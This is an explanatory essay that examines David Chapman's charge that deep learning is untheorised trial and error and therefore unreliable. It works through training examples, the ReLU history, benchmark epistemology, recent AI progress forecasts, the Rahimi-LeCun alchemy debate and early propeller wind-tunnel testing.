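# The charge of neuro-mythology: can AI systems that work without a theory be trusted?

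## How neural networks are built by trial and selection

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. It is used to build chatbots, image generators, speech recognisers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers write a training procedure that sets the numbers, of which a large system has billions. People developed much of this procedure by trying things and keeping what worked. The writer David Chapman argues in "Gradient Dissent", the companion to his book "Better without AI", that systems made this way fail too often to be safe.

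### What a network computes

A neural network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. The inputs might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the outputs a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. The network computes the outputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function (the activation function) to the total. The result goes on to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in their textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the training examples show what the last layer must produce but not what the others should do.

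The same chapter works through a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, a task called "exclusive or". A single weighted sum cannot do this, and the best a purely linear model can do is output 0.5 every time. A network with two hidden units can do it. Both units add the two inputs together, the first with a bias of 0 and the second with a bias of −1, and both replace a negative total with zero. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. For inputs 0 and 1, the hidden units are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For inputs 1 and 1, they are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Two zeros also give 0.

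A person can pick those weights by thinking about the problem, but nobody can do that for billions of weights, and training rarely produces whole numbers like these.

### How training changes the weights

Training needs examples with known answers and some measure of error. The smallest possible network has one input, one weight, and an output equal to their product. If the weight starts at 1 and the input is 2, the network outputs 2. If the right answer is 6, the output is off by 4, and squaring that difference gives an error of 16.

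The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Here it is twice the difference between output and target, times the input, which gives 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising the weight will lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, by the size of the gradient times a step size (or learning rate). With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the error has dropped to 0.64. One more step brings the weight to 2.92 and the error below 0.03, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, which gives an output of exactly 6.

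The step size matters a lot. A step size of 0.3 would have moved the weight to 5.8 and almost doubled the error, to 31.36, and further steps would have increased it more. In this toy case, simple algebra shows that any positive step size below 0.25 works and any above it makes the error keep growing. For a large network, people mostly try several values and see which ones work.

In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation accounts for these indirect effects to compute a gradient for every weight. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as two passes. The forward pass computes each unit's output, layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each unit in the layer below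 contributed, then repeats this for each earlier layer. Gradient descent then uses the gradients to adjust all the weights.

A small experiment in their paper shows what people hope to get from this. The task was to complete facts about two family trees, such as who Colin's aunts are. The three researchers trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through the set 1,500 times, and it then correctly completed the four they had kept back.

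Modern chatbots start from the same basic operation at a much larger scale. As Gyges describes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the "right answer" is usually the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text.

### Held-out tests and the outer loop

The four facts kept back from training are an early example of a held-out test set. A network with enough weights can fit its training examples without learning anything that applies to other examples, so its error on the training examples is a poor guide to its error on new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the average error on the test examples, which anyone can compute, from the average error over the whole population of cases, which is what people want to know. The first is a fair estimate of the second on three conditions: the test examples must have played no part in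 making the model, they must be drawn independently from the population that the claim is about, and there must be enough of them.

Training adjusts the weights, and people adjust the rest of the setup in an outer loop around training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what can be varied: the architecture (how many layers, how wide, connected in what way), the data, the task that defines the error, and the learning rule with its settings, such as the step size. Researchers change something, train again, and keep the change if the held-out score improves. This is experimental variation, and it doesn't require knowing why a change helped. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to arrive, but they write that the field's methods still come "largely through trial and error rather than first principles". The textbook likewise says that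 it is usually impossible to predict which kind of hidden unit will work best, so the designer picks one on a hunch, trains a network and looks at the score.

Choosing the best of fifty variants is itself a way of fitting the data, which makes the first of the three conditions harder to meet. The standard precaution is to split the examples into three sets. Developers fit the weights on the training set, choose between variants using the validation set, and leave the test set untouched until the final measurement.

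Across the field, the outer loop runs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems and often accompanied by a public leaderboard. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the rules as "Anything goes on the training set", after which the models compete on the test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the benchmark the only mechanism that moderates what researchers do. The scores seem to remain more reliable than one would expect, given that many teams tune against the same test examples for years. The blog post *train test split* (2025) quotes the verdict that it is "incredibly hard to adaptively overfit to a test set", and its author finds this surprising but accepts it.

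### From sigmoid units to rectified linear units

The activation function illustrates the outer loop well, because a tiny change to it had a large effect. For decades most networks used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The common version, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that there were good reasons to guess that the sigmoid would work: its output range is sensible, its curve is smooth, and its formula has useful links to probability theory.

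The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the slope of the activation function at every layer. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, and for an input of 5 it is already under 0.01. Ten layers of sigmoid units therefore shrink the gradient by a factor of at least a million, unless large weights make up for it. The weights in the early layers then hardly change. *Evolution of Activation Functions* (2021) describes the result as a deep network that barely learns from its examples. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a cruder function that passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active.

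The argument did not directly determine which activation functions people used, though it looks decisive in hindsight. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, rectification goes back at least to the 1970s, and sigmoids displaced it in the 1980s, perhaps because they do better in very small networks. By the early 2000s people avoided ReLUs because of what the textbook calls a "somewhat superstitious belief" that an activation function must not have a sharp corner.

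What changed their minds was a run of experiments. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) took an object-recognition system and varied its parts: the nonlinear functions, learned filters against random ones, one stage of processing against two. An experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what the part contributes is an ablation. The largest gain came from nonlinearities that included rectification together with a step that evens out local contrast. (Their rectifier took the absolute value of a sigmoid-shaped curve, so it was a cousin of the ReLU and not the thing itself.)

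Two years later Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, compared ReLUs with tanh, a rescaled sigmoid that tends to train better than the original. They also had a theoretical worry to deal with. A unit stuck at zero passes no gradient back, so the flat half of the ReLU might harm training. To find out, they added softplus, a smoothed ReLU that never quite reaches zero. These were the test errors for networks trained in the plain way, from labelled examples only:

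| Test images | ReLU | tanh | softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% |

The ReLU did best in all four comparisons, which suggested that the worry about zeros was misplaced. But when the networks first went through a preliminary stage of training without labels, a common practice at the time, tanh came out slightly ahead on the digits and softplus on the photographs.

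The explanations came later and were tentative. Glorot and colleagues hypothesised that zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer stay active, and they thought that many exact zeros might be an advantage in themselves. A decade later, *Evolution of Activation Functions* still described it as unclear whether this sparseness helps learning. Research on deep training in general had followed a similar order. Researchers began to train deep networks successfully around 2006, and in 2010 Glorot and Bengio set out to learn why the standard method had done so badly, in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*.

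Theory played some part in this change, since the shrinking gradient is a real reason to drop sigmoids from hidden layers. But it doesn't determine which replacement is best, so researchers relied on trial. The textbook gives the example of a cosine, tested on the digit benchmark, to show that many unpublished functions do as well as the popular ones. Researchers have continued to introduce variants of the ReLU, and Meta's Llama 3.1 language model uses a more complicated function called SwiGLU.

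### Three things people mean by a theory

Anyone who builds a neural network knows its arithmetic, learning rule and objective completely, because, as Gyges points out, the network would not run unless all three were in the code. People who complain that deep learning has no theory mean that something beyond this is missing, but they do not all mean the same thing.

Some people use "theory" to mean a theory of training, which predicts how a network's performance depends on its design, its data and how it is trained. Others mean a mechanism account, which describes the computation inside a particular trained model. Engineers and regulators often mean a guarantee, which is a proved or statistically supported limit on how the system will behave over a stated range of cases.

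The one-weight network has all three. The theory of its training is that a step size of 0.1 cuts the distance to the right weight by a factor of five with each step, and that any step size above 0.25 fails. The account of its mechanism is that the trained network triples its input. The guarantee is that the output will not exceed 30 for any input between 0 and 10.

In large networks, having one of the three does not ensure having the others. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory of training is emerging, expect it to predict averages and broad statistics, which they contrast with rigorous worst-case bounds. Even if that theory fully succeeded, an engineer could still have no limit on what a given model might do. They also distinguish their project from the effort to reverse-engineer trained models, comparing the first to physics and the second to biology. A guarantee requires neither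 kind of understanding, because a large enough held-out test that meets the three conditions supports a limit on the average error of a system that nobody can explain.

It is also possible to do well with none of the three. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that gradient descent might settle on a poor set of weights when a much better one existed. They had no proof that it wouldn't, but it had very rarely happened in the many tasks they had tried, and they added that a few extra connections usually fixed the problem.

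### Capability and reliability

A capability claim is a claim that a system can do a particular kind of task under stated conditions. Reliability is how often the system does the task correctly on the cases that arise in use. The ReLU network in the table could read handwritten digits, in the ordinary sense, with an error rate of 1.43%. If its mistakes are independent, it would misread at least one digit in about 7% of five-digit postcodes. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to a letter when its postcode is misread.

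The outer loop selects whichever option scores better, even if that score is poor. On the colour photographs, the ReLU beat both alternatives but was still wrong about half the time. That was a real advance in method, since guessing among the ten categories would be wrong nine times in ten, yet nobody should have relied on the network to sort photographs.

Even a good score measures performance only on the cases tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. A digit reader built on clean scans may later encounter crumpled envelopes and faded ink, and then the second of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions no longer holds. How much this undermines a benchmark result is disputed. According to the verdict quoted in *train test split*, performance on new data is "not predictable from benchmarking". The post's author thinks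 this goes too far, because a test set built to mirror the place of use can predict performance there very well. The author adds that many teams outside universities keep adding new cases to their test data and move the old ones into the training set.

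## The charge of neuro-mythology and how it has fared

David Chapman makes this charge in "Backpropaganda: Anti-Rational Neuro-Mythology", a chapter of "Gradient Dissent". In the notes to the authorised audiobook, Chapman (2024) summarises the chapter as arguing that current AI comes from "experimental variation of mechanisms, unguided by theoretical principles". The resulting systems can do amazing things, he writes, but they are also "extremely error-prone and therefore unsafe", and people justify continuing in this direction with misleading talk about "neural networks". In the notes to the preceding chapter, Chapman (2024) calls the networks "unfixably unreliable" and "inherently limited in capabilities". Developments over the past two years have greatly weakened the claim about capabilities but have done much less to settle the one about reliability.

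### The argument step by step

Chapman's summary is only a few sentences long, and it leaves out a step that the argument needs. With that step put back, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers produce current AI systems by experimental variation, without guidance from theory. (Chapman's claim.)
2. Experimental variation gives nobody grounds to expect that a system will do well on cases that nobody has tried. (A reconstruction, though his earlier writing supports it.)
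3. The systems make errors often. (Chapman's claim.)
4. Talk of neurons hides these weaknesses. (Close to Chapman's claim, which is that the talk is misleading and justifies continuing.)
5. So the success of the systems to date is no sound basis for trusting them. (A reconstruction. Chapman's own conclusion is that the systems are unsafe and the direction misguided.)

The argument depends most on the step about untried cases. Frequent errors alone need not make a system unsafe. If a translation program gets one sentence in twenty wrong, and keeps to that rate on similar text, a publisher can hire an editor and budget for the corrections. The problem is not knowing whether the rate will hold on a different sort of text. Talk of neurons may explain why people tolerate this uncertainty, but the systems would be just as safe or unsafe if everyone called them "adjustable functions".

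But the step is too strong, because a fair held-out test supports an estimate of the average error on untried cases of the same kind, however the developers built the system. A narrower claim survives, which is that people could use a good theory to predict what will happen in cases unlike the tested ones, and they can't do this from a test score alone.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes that theory lags behind practice. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich told Communications of the ACM that experimental work on deep networks "has far outpaced theoretical analysis". *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) opens with "Modern AI works, but we don't know why", and then proposes some principles to explain it. In 2017 Ali Rahimi went further and compared machine learning to alchemy, a comparison Yann LeCun objected to. Chapman's word "unguided" is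 still a little too strong, since theory did give researchers a reason to drop sigmoid units.

### Six yardsticks and a dishwasher

Chapman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI and built AI programs, had made a milder version of the case in 2018 in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on his website Meaningness. He argues there that AI has always borrowed its standards from at least six fields, that these standards conflict, and that AI can't simply pick one. The table lists the six fields and how he thinks AI tends to fall short of each field's standards or misuse them.

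| Yardstick | What counts as progress | Chapman's complaint about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science | New truths and broader explanations | Papers report scores without testing a hypothesis |
| Engineering | Well-understood methods that solve well-specified practical problems | Few AI methods are well understood |
| Mathematics | Proofs that also explain something | An algorithm that provably succeeds "in the limit" may be hopeless on any real computer |
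| Philosophy | Convincing arguments about what minds are | Researchers try to prove their intuitions instead of testing them |
| Design | Something useful that people like, made for a problem nobody can state exactly | Researchers swap the messy problem for a tidy one and keep the old name |
| Spectacle | Amazement that moves people to act | Demonstrations suggest more ability than the program has |

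The complaint about science matters most for the missing step. According to Chapman, a typical paper applies a network to a task and reports that it got "Z% correct". He considers this a fact without a hypothesis, like noting that today's squid is bigger than the last one. A hypothesis would be that cold water makes squid grow huge by lengthening their lives, because that has consequences elsewhere and could turn out to be false. For a network, a hypothesis would explain why it scored Z%, which would also have implications for its performance on similar problems. To test it, researchers would have to run many variants of the program on many variants of the task, and try quite different programs as well. Chapman accepts that this is too much to ask of a single project, but he criticizes the field as a whole for often not doing the work that individual projects leave out.

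His remarks on engineering nearly state the missing step. A company may find that its AI system has raised the click rate on advertisements by 0.73%, but if nobody knows quite why, he writes, "that might reverse tomorrow".

Some experiments meet Chapman's standard, such as the softplus comparison by Glorot and colleagues, which tested a definite hypothesis. He has since acknowledged work of this kind. In the notes on Fluidity, the podcast that carries the audiobook, he calls the best research on training "scientifically excellent". He objects there that the hypotheses are mostly about what happens during training, while users and the public need to know what the trained system will do.

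The Meaningness essay also presents an early version of the charge about neurons, as an imaginary conversation. A critic asks whether it is a problem that researchers mostly can't explain why their systems work. The researcher answers that nobody understands brains either, and brains work. When the critic suggests trying harder to find out, the researcher replies that brains are holistic and so can't be analysed. Chapman admits that this may be a comic exaggeration, but he means it to show how a comparison with brains can both reassure people that the whole programme will succeed and excuse them from explaining any particular part of it.

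Chapman's best-known example illustrates spectacle. Suppose someone in the 1950s who has never come across a dishwasher sees a television advertisement for one. It shows a pile of dirty dishes in the sink, then the same dishes stacked and gleaming. The viewer might reasonably imagine a two-armed robot standing at the sink, and such a robot could surely also vacuum the floor, change the baby and make the bed. But a dishwasher is a box that sprays hot water. It gets glasses cleaner than Chapman can, so the advertisement is honest in showing a performance that is in a sense superhuman, but that performance has no bearing on making beds. The machine also avoids what would be hardest for a robot, picking up greasy plates that lie at odd angles, because a person loads it. Somebody still has to wash the big pots and the delicate glasses by hand.

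The example is a good argument against assuming that a machine that succeeds at one task will succeed at another that looks about as hard. People need to know something about how the machine works to make that inference. The example is a much weaker argument against relying on a machine for a task it has been doing all along. Many people who don't know how a dishwasher works rightly trust it with their plates, because they have learned from experience what it can and can't wash, and the plates don't change much from day to day. Experience is a less reliable guide with a chatbot, because users keep bringing it new kinds of request, and nothing about a request shows that the chatbot will handle it badly.

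### Papert's version from 1988

Much of this argument is older than deep learning. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and educational theorist at MIT, and Marvin Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), which many people took as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The networks were back by the late 1980s under the name of connectionism, and Papert tried to explain the revival in *One AI or Many?* (1988). He acknowledged his own stake in the story, noting that the standard history cast him and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

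Papert thought connectionism drew some of its support from what the MIT scholar Sherry Turkle called a "sustaining myth". The myth here was that ordinary intuitions about keeping different jobs apart would look naive once people understood networks more deeply. He also applied the phrase to computers. He said the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", although connectionists credited powerful new machines for their progress. He thought supercomputers helped by impressing a public that had vaguely heard of them. He saw biology's role similarly. The models borrowed its metaphors without depending on its technical findings, which is very close to what Chapman means by neuro-mythology.

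Papert's main example, taken from the connectionists' own manifesto, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), was a network that learned "exclusive or" through training rather than having its weights set by hand. It needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle, each time receiving one of the four possible pairs of inputs and a signal showing whether its answer was right. Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or by how laboriously it learned. Believers could take the result as a triumph and sceptics as a joke, but he thought neither reaction taught anyone much.

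Papert preferred to ask what networks are good for, which shifts attention from the machine to the task. He wanted to know which tasks a given network would learn faster or more slowly, and whether a theory of tasks could explain the figure of 2,232. He and Minsky had developed something like this for the simplest networks, those with a single layer. A small one can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a figure is a single connected object or several separate pieces. They also proved that a combined task can be harder than its parts. "Exclusive or" is a mild case. A network has to learn to answer yes to one-zero and yes to zero-one, and learning both together is much harder than learning either alone. They showed that in some cases the extra difficulty can be arbitrarily large.

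Papert also warned that the connectionists had tested their ideas only on toy problems, with no theoretical analysis to show that performance would hold up at realistic sizes, and that networks "scale very badly". His warning about scale has not held up. Networks with billions of weights now do things that nobody in 1988 could get a small one to do. He was right that the analysis was missing, but its absence didn't show that large networks would fail, and his theorems covered only networks much simpler than the ones that later succeeded.

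Chapman's rule was to assume "the possibility of guilt until innocence can be established". This is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a machine, who has a good deal to lose from misplaced trust. But the rule counts every gap in knowledge as a likely failure, which makes it a poor way to forecast what machines will be able to do in ten years. Chapman's charge includes both a warning about reliance and a forecast, and his caution may have misled him on the forecast.

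### Whether the systems are inherently limited

Calling something "inherently limited in capabilities" is only worth doing if the limits are fairly close, since everything has limits. The Meaningness essay gives some idea of where Chapman expected them in 2018. He thought there was "significantly less" to deep learning's spectacular demonstrations than met the eye. He wondered whether a network that translated Chinese was doing more than storing pairs of short phrases in an expensive lookup table. He doubted that machine-learning research was leading to a general-purpose household robot, though he expected it might yield a steady stream of software that saves mental effort. He answered "Who knows?" to the question of how soon superintelligent AI might come.

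If the limits had been close, the people who expected rapid progress should have been disappointed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked this by scoring forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

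Todd's own forecasts, which critics had said relied on company hype, were also too low. In March 2025 he projected that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Revenue is a loose measure of ability, since people pay for all sorts of things, but it is evidence from outside the laboratories. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the gains extend well beyond test scores.

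The boldest forecasters did overshoot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the scenario *AI 2027*, which made numerical predictions about AI development from 2025 through 2027 and had AI reaching superintelligence in that period. In February they estimated that actual progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July, with more data, about 75%. The result depends somewhat on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, though they thought this a worse indicator. Most people had found the scenario extreme, so even three-quarters of its pace is substantial progress.

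As a claim about limits anywhere near the level of 2024, Chapman's "inherently limited" has failed, though it may still hold for some particular abilities, and a score on a mathematics test is no evidence about household robots. Chapman could answer that the technology has changed since he wrote. Todd lists four drivers of progress: pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, mostly on text), reinforcement learning (training by reward), giving models more computation while they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A critic of 2023's chatbots might say that the limits were real and that the later additions got round them. But Chapman's claim was about "neural networks" in general, and all four drivers build on networks whose weights come from training. The additions also came largely from the trial and error he objects to.

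The step from missing theory to limited ability was never very secure, because a system that nobody understands could turn out to be either weak or alarmingly strong. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a new ability in an AI as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". This refers to gradient descent's trial and error with the weights, while Chapman means researchers' trial and error with everything else, but the complaint about ignorance is much the same. The book reaches the opposite conclusion from his, that AI is likely to become far too capable for people who can't shape how it behaves.

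Todd's record also bears on the step about untried cases. His central claim in 2025 was that the four drivers would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He got his figures by extending the trend, which requires no account of what happens inside a network. So experimental variation did support an expectation about systems that nobody had yet built, and the gains didn't reverse. The expectation was right about the direction but off by a factor of almost three on FrontierMath, and a theory of training might have done better. An expectation about future models in general is also of limited help to a hospital that wants to know what one of them will do with an unusual patient.

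### Whether they are unfixably unreliable

A system can become much more capable without becoming reliable enough to leave alone. The FrontierMath result shows that errors on a given set of problems can become much rarer, but people give better systems longer and harder jobs, in which mistakes have more chances to occur. If a system gets each step of a job right 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. To complete all ten 94% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.4% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a system may catch some of its own, so its actual success rate on long jobs could be higher or lower than this calculation suggests, and a score on separate problems isn't enough to determine it.

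Chapman regards the unreliability of text generators such as ChatGPT as "inherent in their underlying technology". Whether that makes it unfixable depends on what counts as a fix. If a fix must eliminate all errors, the systems are unfixable, but human accountants can't meet that standard either. If errors only have to become rare enough for a particular use, the answer will differ between drafting a letter and setting the dose of a drug, and it may change with newer models. Nobody could know in 2024 that errors would never become rare enough for any use.

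On a more interesting reading, the problem is that nobody can trace an error to its cause and remove it. An engineer who finds a cracked joint can look for the bad weld, then check every other weld made the same way. Developers can retrain a network until a particular mistake becomes rare in their tests, but without an account of the network's mechanism, they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only covered the examples they thought to include. This version of the claim would still hold if the error rate fell sharply, and it concerns the cases that nobody has tried.

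Chapman himself gives the best reply to the charge. Later in "Gradient Dissent", according to the notes on Fluidity, he argues that at least one class of networks, image classifiers, can be understood in terms of the steps they carry out. He thinks they get their power by checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. Such an account can be used to predict mistakes. A network that recognises leopards by their spots should misclassify a leopard-print sofa, and the chapter links to a 2015 blog post about one. He also writes that this kind of understanding can lead to more reliable systems, and that enforcing engineering norms on the field could make them "considerably safer". If he is right, "unfixably" is too strong for at least some networks. He might fairly respond that sorting photographs is very different from what a chatbot does, and that researchers have neglected this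 kind of analysis.

He would rather start again with text generators. He thinks "quite different methods" could plausibly fix all their defects, including unreliability and cost. He then asks whether that would be good or bad, a reasonable question since the rest of his book is about the harm that powerful AI might do.

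## Judging the precedent of technologies that worked before they were understood

The most common reply to the charge is that useful devices often come before their theory. People built telescopes and steam engines long before anyone could explain them properly, so on this view deep learning is at an early stage of a familiar history. This is true of many inventions, but people have also trusted some devices and treatments too soon, so the precedent is less reassuring about what to do until a theory arrives.

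### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an influential older paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly depended on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly. Alchemists made many practical discoveries, so the word wasn't purely an insult. Rahimi thought their way of working was good enough for photo-sharing services, but he wanted something better for systems that affect health care and public debate.

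Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook at the time, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He listed inventions that preceded their theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, he wrote, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though it worked in practice. They turned to methods that allowed proofs, which he compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

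Both sides conceded a good deal. LeCun agreed that "we need better understanding of our methods" and told Rahimi to help supply it. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) said they weren't asking anyone to invent more slowly. They mostly wanted better experiments, like those a physicist runs to explain a puzzle, and cared less about theorems. They regretted that Rahimi had panicked on stage and skipped a sentence admiring batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, which nobody understood but which worked "amazingly well in practice".

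They also withdrew part of their evidence. The talk had given three examples of gradient descent going wrong after a trivial change, and a colleague traced one of them to an ordinary software bug. The program had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, which made it divide by zero. The other two examples, which remained valid, showed that adding up the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different solution.

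After these concessions, the two sides hardly disagreed about whether invention may come before theory. But LeCun's list contains only successes. The alchemists who tried to turn lead into gold also worked ahead of theory and could have made the same argument. The list is good evidence that a device can work without a theory, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good unexplained device from a bad one. Looking at how people tested such devices is more useful for that.

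### Forty-eight wooden propellers

The aeroplane propeller is an unusually well-documented case. During the First World War, designers had no theory good enough to calculate how a propeller of a given shape would perform, so William Durand and Everett Lesley measured performance in a small wind tunnel at Stanford University. According to Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, they tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926 under a $4,000 contract with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became NASA. Walter Vincenti, an engineer who wrote about the history of engineering, discusses these tests in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* to show how people design things when the theory they need doesn't exist.

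In the method Vincenti called parameter variation, an engineer repeatedly measures a device's performance while systematically changing either the features that define the device or the conditions in which it operates. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces the method back to ancient Greek military engineers, who varied the dimensions of their catapults. The Wright brothers used it to test wings in a homemade wind tunnel, so they had careful measurements, though no full theory of flight, when they built the first aeroplane.

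The first step is to choose which features to vary, and Durand chose five in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*. The most important was the pitch ratio. Pitch is how far a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood, and the pitch ratio is that distance divided by the propeller's diameter. He used ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The other four features had two settings each: whether the pitch was the same all along the blade, how wide the blade was, whether its outline was straight or curved, and whether its driving face was flat or hollowed. The combinations make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, and the two men made all of them from sugar pine, each three feet across.

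Next they ran each propeller in the tunnel. They kept the wind roughly steady, changed the speed of rotation, and recorded the thrust, the torque (the turning force needed to drive the propeller) and the density of the air.

Durand's last step was to plot the results against V/ND, so that they applied to other sizes and speeds. Here V is the forward speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter, so V/ND is the distance the propeller moves forward in one turn, measured in diameters. Two propellers of the same shape and the same V/ND should behave alike, with a thrust proportional to the density of the air, the square of the speed and the square of the diameter.

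In his worked example, a designer wants an eight-foot version of propeller No. 1, turning 1,200 times a minute on an aeroplane flying at 72 miles per hour at 3,000 feet. That is 105.6 feet per second and 20 turns per second, so V/ND is 105.6 ÷ (20 × 8) = 0.66. The chart for No. 1 gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685 at that value. Multiplying this by the air density (0.071 pounds per cubic foot), the speed squared (about 11,152) and the diameter squared (64) gives a thrust of 347 pounds. By a similar calculation, the propeller needs about 90 horsepower and turns 74% of it into useful work. The designer can do this without knowing how the air flows around the blade.

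The result was a catalogue that aircraft engineers used for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes. Durand's charts covered poor propellers as well as good ones, and showed what happened when a designer chose a different propeller or flew one at a speed it didn't suit. This is an important difference from the outer loop of deep learning, where developers who keep whatever scores best end up with one good system.

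### Why a small model was good evidence about a large one

A buyer of an eight-foot propeller might reasonably ask why a three-foot model should count for much. To answer this, Durand listed about fifteen things that could affect a propeller, from its diameter to the stickiness of the air and the springiness of the wood. He then used the mathematics of physical units to reduce the problem to five ratios that should be equal for the model and the original, assuming both had exactly the same shape.

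Engineers can easily match V/ND between a model and a full-size propeller, but the other ratios are harder to match. To match the ratio for the air's viscosity, a smaller propeller needs a proportionally faster wind. For the eight-foot propeller at 72 miles per hour, the three-foot model would need a wind of 192 miles per hour, and most of the Stanford tests used 30 or 40. So the engineers matched V/ND, hoped that the other ratios mattered little, and looked for ways to check. Durand admitted that only experience could justify this.

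In one check, four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, gave nearly the same coefficients. A harder check came in 1924, with five full-sized propellers on a real aeroplane. Lesley's team first glided the aeroplane with the propeller producing almost no thrust, to measure the drag, and then flew it under power at 50 to 135 miles per hour. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, reported that efficiency was close to what the models had suggested, but thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher. The engine had lost about 3.5% of its power during the tests, so the flight figures weren't exact either, but a designer can allow for an error of this size.

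Propeller designers therefore had a well-founded theory of scaling and knew roughly how inaccurate it was, although they lacked an adequate theory of the airflow.

### The engine cover that stopped working

Fred Weick, an engineer at NACA's Langley laboratory, learned the method from the propeller tests and applied it to engine covers, or cowlings. Designers usually left the cylinders of an air-cooled engine sticking out into the wind, which cooled them but caused a lot of drag. Weick's team tried ten arrangements, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one, and adjusted each until the engine stayed cool enough. Hansen describes the result as surprising. The full cover reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one and raised the top speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

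In early 1929 the laboratory put the same kind of cover on all three engines of a Fokker. The cover on the nose engine helped about as much as everyone expected, but the covers on the two engines under the wings didn't help at all, because the air could not flow smoothly through the widening gap between engine and wing. Weick's team solved this problem with more variation, testing 21 engine positions. They found that the engine should sit directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. Most large American aircraft after 1932 used roughly that arrangement.

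A few years later the method stalled. New tests produced a "maze of contradictory data", and engineers suspected that something mysterious determined how well a cover worked. Theodore Theodorsen, a physicist and engineer at Langley, revived the programme. His team went on testing many shapes, but they also measured the air pressure inside and outside the cover, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on drag and engine temperature. They found that the prize-winning early designs had cooled the engine by letting far too much air through. With that knowledge, engineers could reduce the total drag a great deal further.

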